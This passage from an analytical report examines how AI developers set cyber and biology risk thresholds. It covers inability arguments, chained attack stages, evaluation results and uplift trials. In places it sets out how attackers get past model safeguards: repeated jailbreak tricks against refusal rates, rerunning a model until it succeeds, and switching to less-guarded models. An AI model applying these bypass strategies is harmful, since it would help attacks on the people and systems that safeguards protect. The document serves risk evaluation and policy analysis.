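The step must also be one that attackers can't get past without the model. In Irregular's single-task tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of the time at evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower score doesn't show that evasion is the bottleneck, because a skilled group can do its own hiding, and the builders of the fully automated system that Google's analysts found gave up stealth on purpose.

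The skill GPT-5.2-Codex lacked was consistency, and an attacker can make up for that even more simply by running the model again, as long as the failures don't alert anyone.

The choice of test can also make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI says a high score on its consistency test isn't proof of dangerous ability, because the test covers only web applications. A low score isn't proof of its absence either, since a model could do badly on web applications and still be good at attacking operating systems. Testers can also disagree about what a model has failed to do. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets", while OpenAI's experts reported that it had built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. A company with only Irregular's result could have argued that Astra was below Critical.

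#### Several small gains

Small gains at several stages multiply, so testing each stage separately can miss a large combined gain. If a company accepted a gain of up to 1.5 times at each of seven stages, a model that made every stage 1.4 times as likely to succeed would pass all seven tests and still make a full attack more than ten times as likely to succeed. To catch this, the company would have to multiply the gains or test the whole chain.

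#### Models that improve within months

Even a correct inability argument holds only for a limited time. OpenAI first rated a model Critical less than seven months after it first treated one as High. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had expected Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, to remain unsolved "for a lot longer" than it did. A released model can also gain abilities when somebody connects it to better tools, and anyone can retrain a model whose parameters are public. Google DeepMind's early-warning levels are meant to leave a margin for such progress.

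Once a company can no longer argue from inability, it has to rely on its safeguards, which in effect add a step to the attack chain. In one set of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance against Astra, an attacker with ten of them would have a 59% chance that at least one worked. (OpenAI also monitors users and runs separate filters, so getting past the model's refusal isn't enough.)

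An attacker can also switch to another company's model. Google DeepMind considers this when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, reasoning that its own release adds little risk if equally capable models with few safeguards are already public. This is true of any single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Anterola and colleagues therefore want common minimum thresholds.

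### Choosing what to test

An inability argument depends on testing the right steps. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies, advises its members to start from the worst plausible attacks and write out the stages, the attacker's skill and other assumptions. It then recommends finding the key bottlenecks where AI could help, which may be at any stage, and concentrating safeguards there. The Forum also suggests matching each threat to particular tests and updating the analysis as attackers change their methods.

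The Forum's report lists the members' own thresholds, which concern quite different bottlenecks. The last column of the table gives the bottleneck inferred from each company's wording.

| Company | What the model does at the threshold | Implied bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (High) | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks | Labour or working exploits |
| Google DeepMind | Adds severe expected harm | None specified |
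| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their use | Expert skill at finding flaws |
| Microsoft (High) | Helps people of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks | Attackers' general skill |
| Meta (first cyber outcome) | Breaks into a well-protected company network by itself | Getting past good defences |
| Meta (third cyber outcome) | Causes widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud | Labour for long conversations with victims |

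The Forum acknowledges that there is no agreement on what counts as "significant" uplift or as good security practice. It also notes that the frameworks generally neglect highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who may be able to do the most harm. A model that only automates routine work could still be useful to these attackers, and a test designed around a novice's bottleneck wouldn't detect that benefit.

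In a RAND trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*) gave 157 people cybersecurity challenges, including three complete attack chains, and let half of the participants use AI. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion rates by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among technically trained participants. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technically trained participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant.

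The speed figures count only people who finished. If AI helped some slower people finish, the comparison understates how much time AI saves. Refusals by the AI models probably also reduced the gains, since half of the people with AI got at least one. The trial tested 2025 models as assistants to people, so it is a poor guide to newer models that complete whole simulated attacks unaided.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend measuring the bottleneck tasks, where a little uplift could quickly increase the number of successful attacks. But in their trial, novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, a mixture of basic skill and the motivation to carry on. It could lead more people to become attackers, and a company that tested only the hardest task would miss it.

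### Why biology has no numerical threshold

OpenAI's High level for biology covers a model that gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, as one of the main bottlenecks, and describes four written tests of it. Astra passed three of the four, and OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI is more cautious about biology than about cybersecurity, where one low score had been enough to keep a model below High. OpenAI says laboratory trials might eventually change its verdict on Astra.

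OpenAI names creative ideas and the design of new pathogens as important bottlenecks for its Critical threshold in biology. Astra scored below the mark on all four of the current design tests, so OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical. OpenAI still uses this argument that a model lacks the necessary ability, though it calls the marks preliminary. Astra came closest on a test with a mark of 0.600. It scored 0.528, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

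Anterola and colleagues tried to turn such wording into numbers that outside auditors could check. They proposed expressing each threshold as the expected harm a model adds per year, adjusted for how widely the company releases it. They worked out illustrative figures for cyberattacks but found the evidence on biology too limited to support any number. Researchers have mostly measured gains at informational stages, and these gains may make little difference while the physical stages stay hard.

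A fourfold gain in planning adds far less harm if the physical work succeeds one time in 1,000 than if it succeeds one time in five. A company that defines its threshold by expected harm would therefore need a fair estimate of how often that work succeeds. Active Site's trial can't provide one because it used harmless substitutes for the real tasks and tested them separately.
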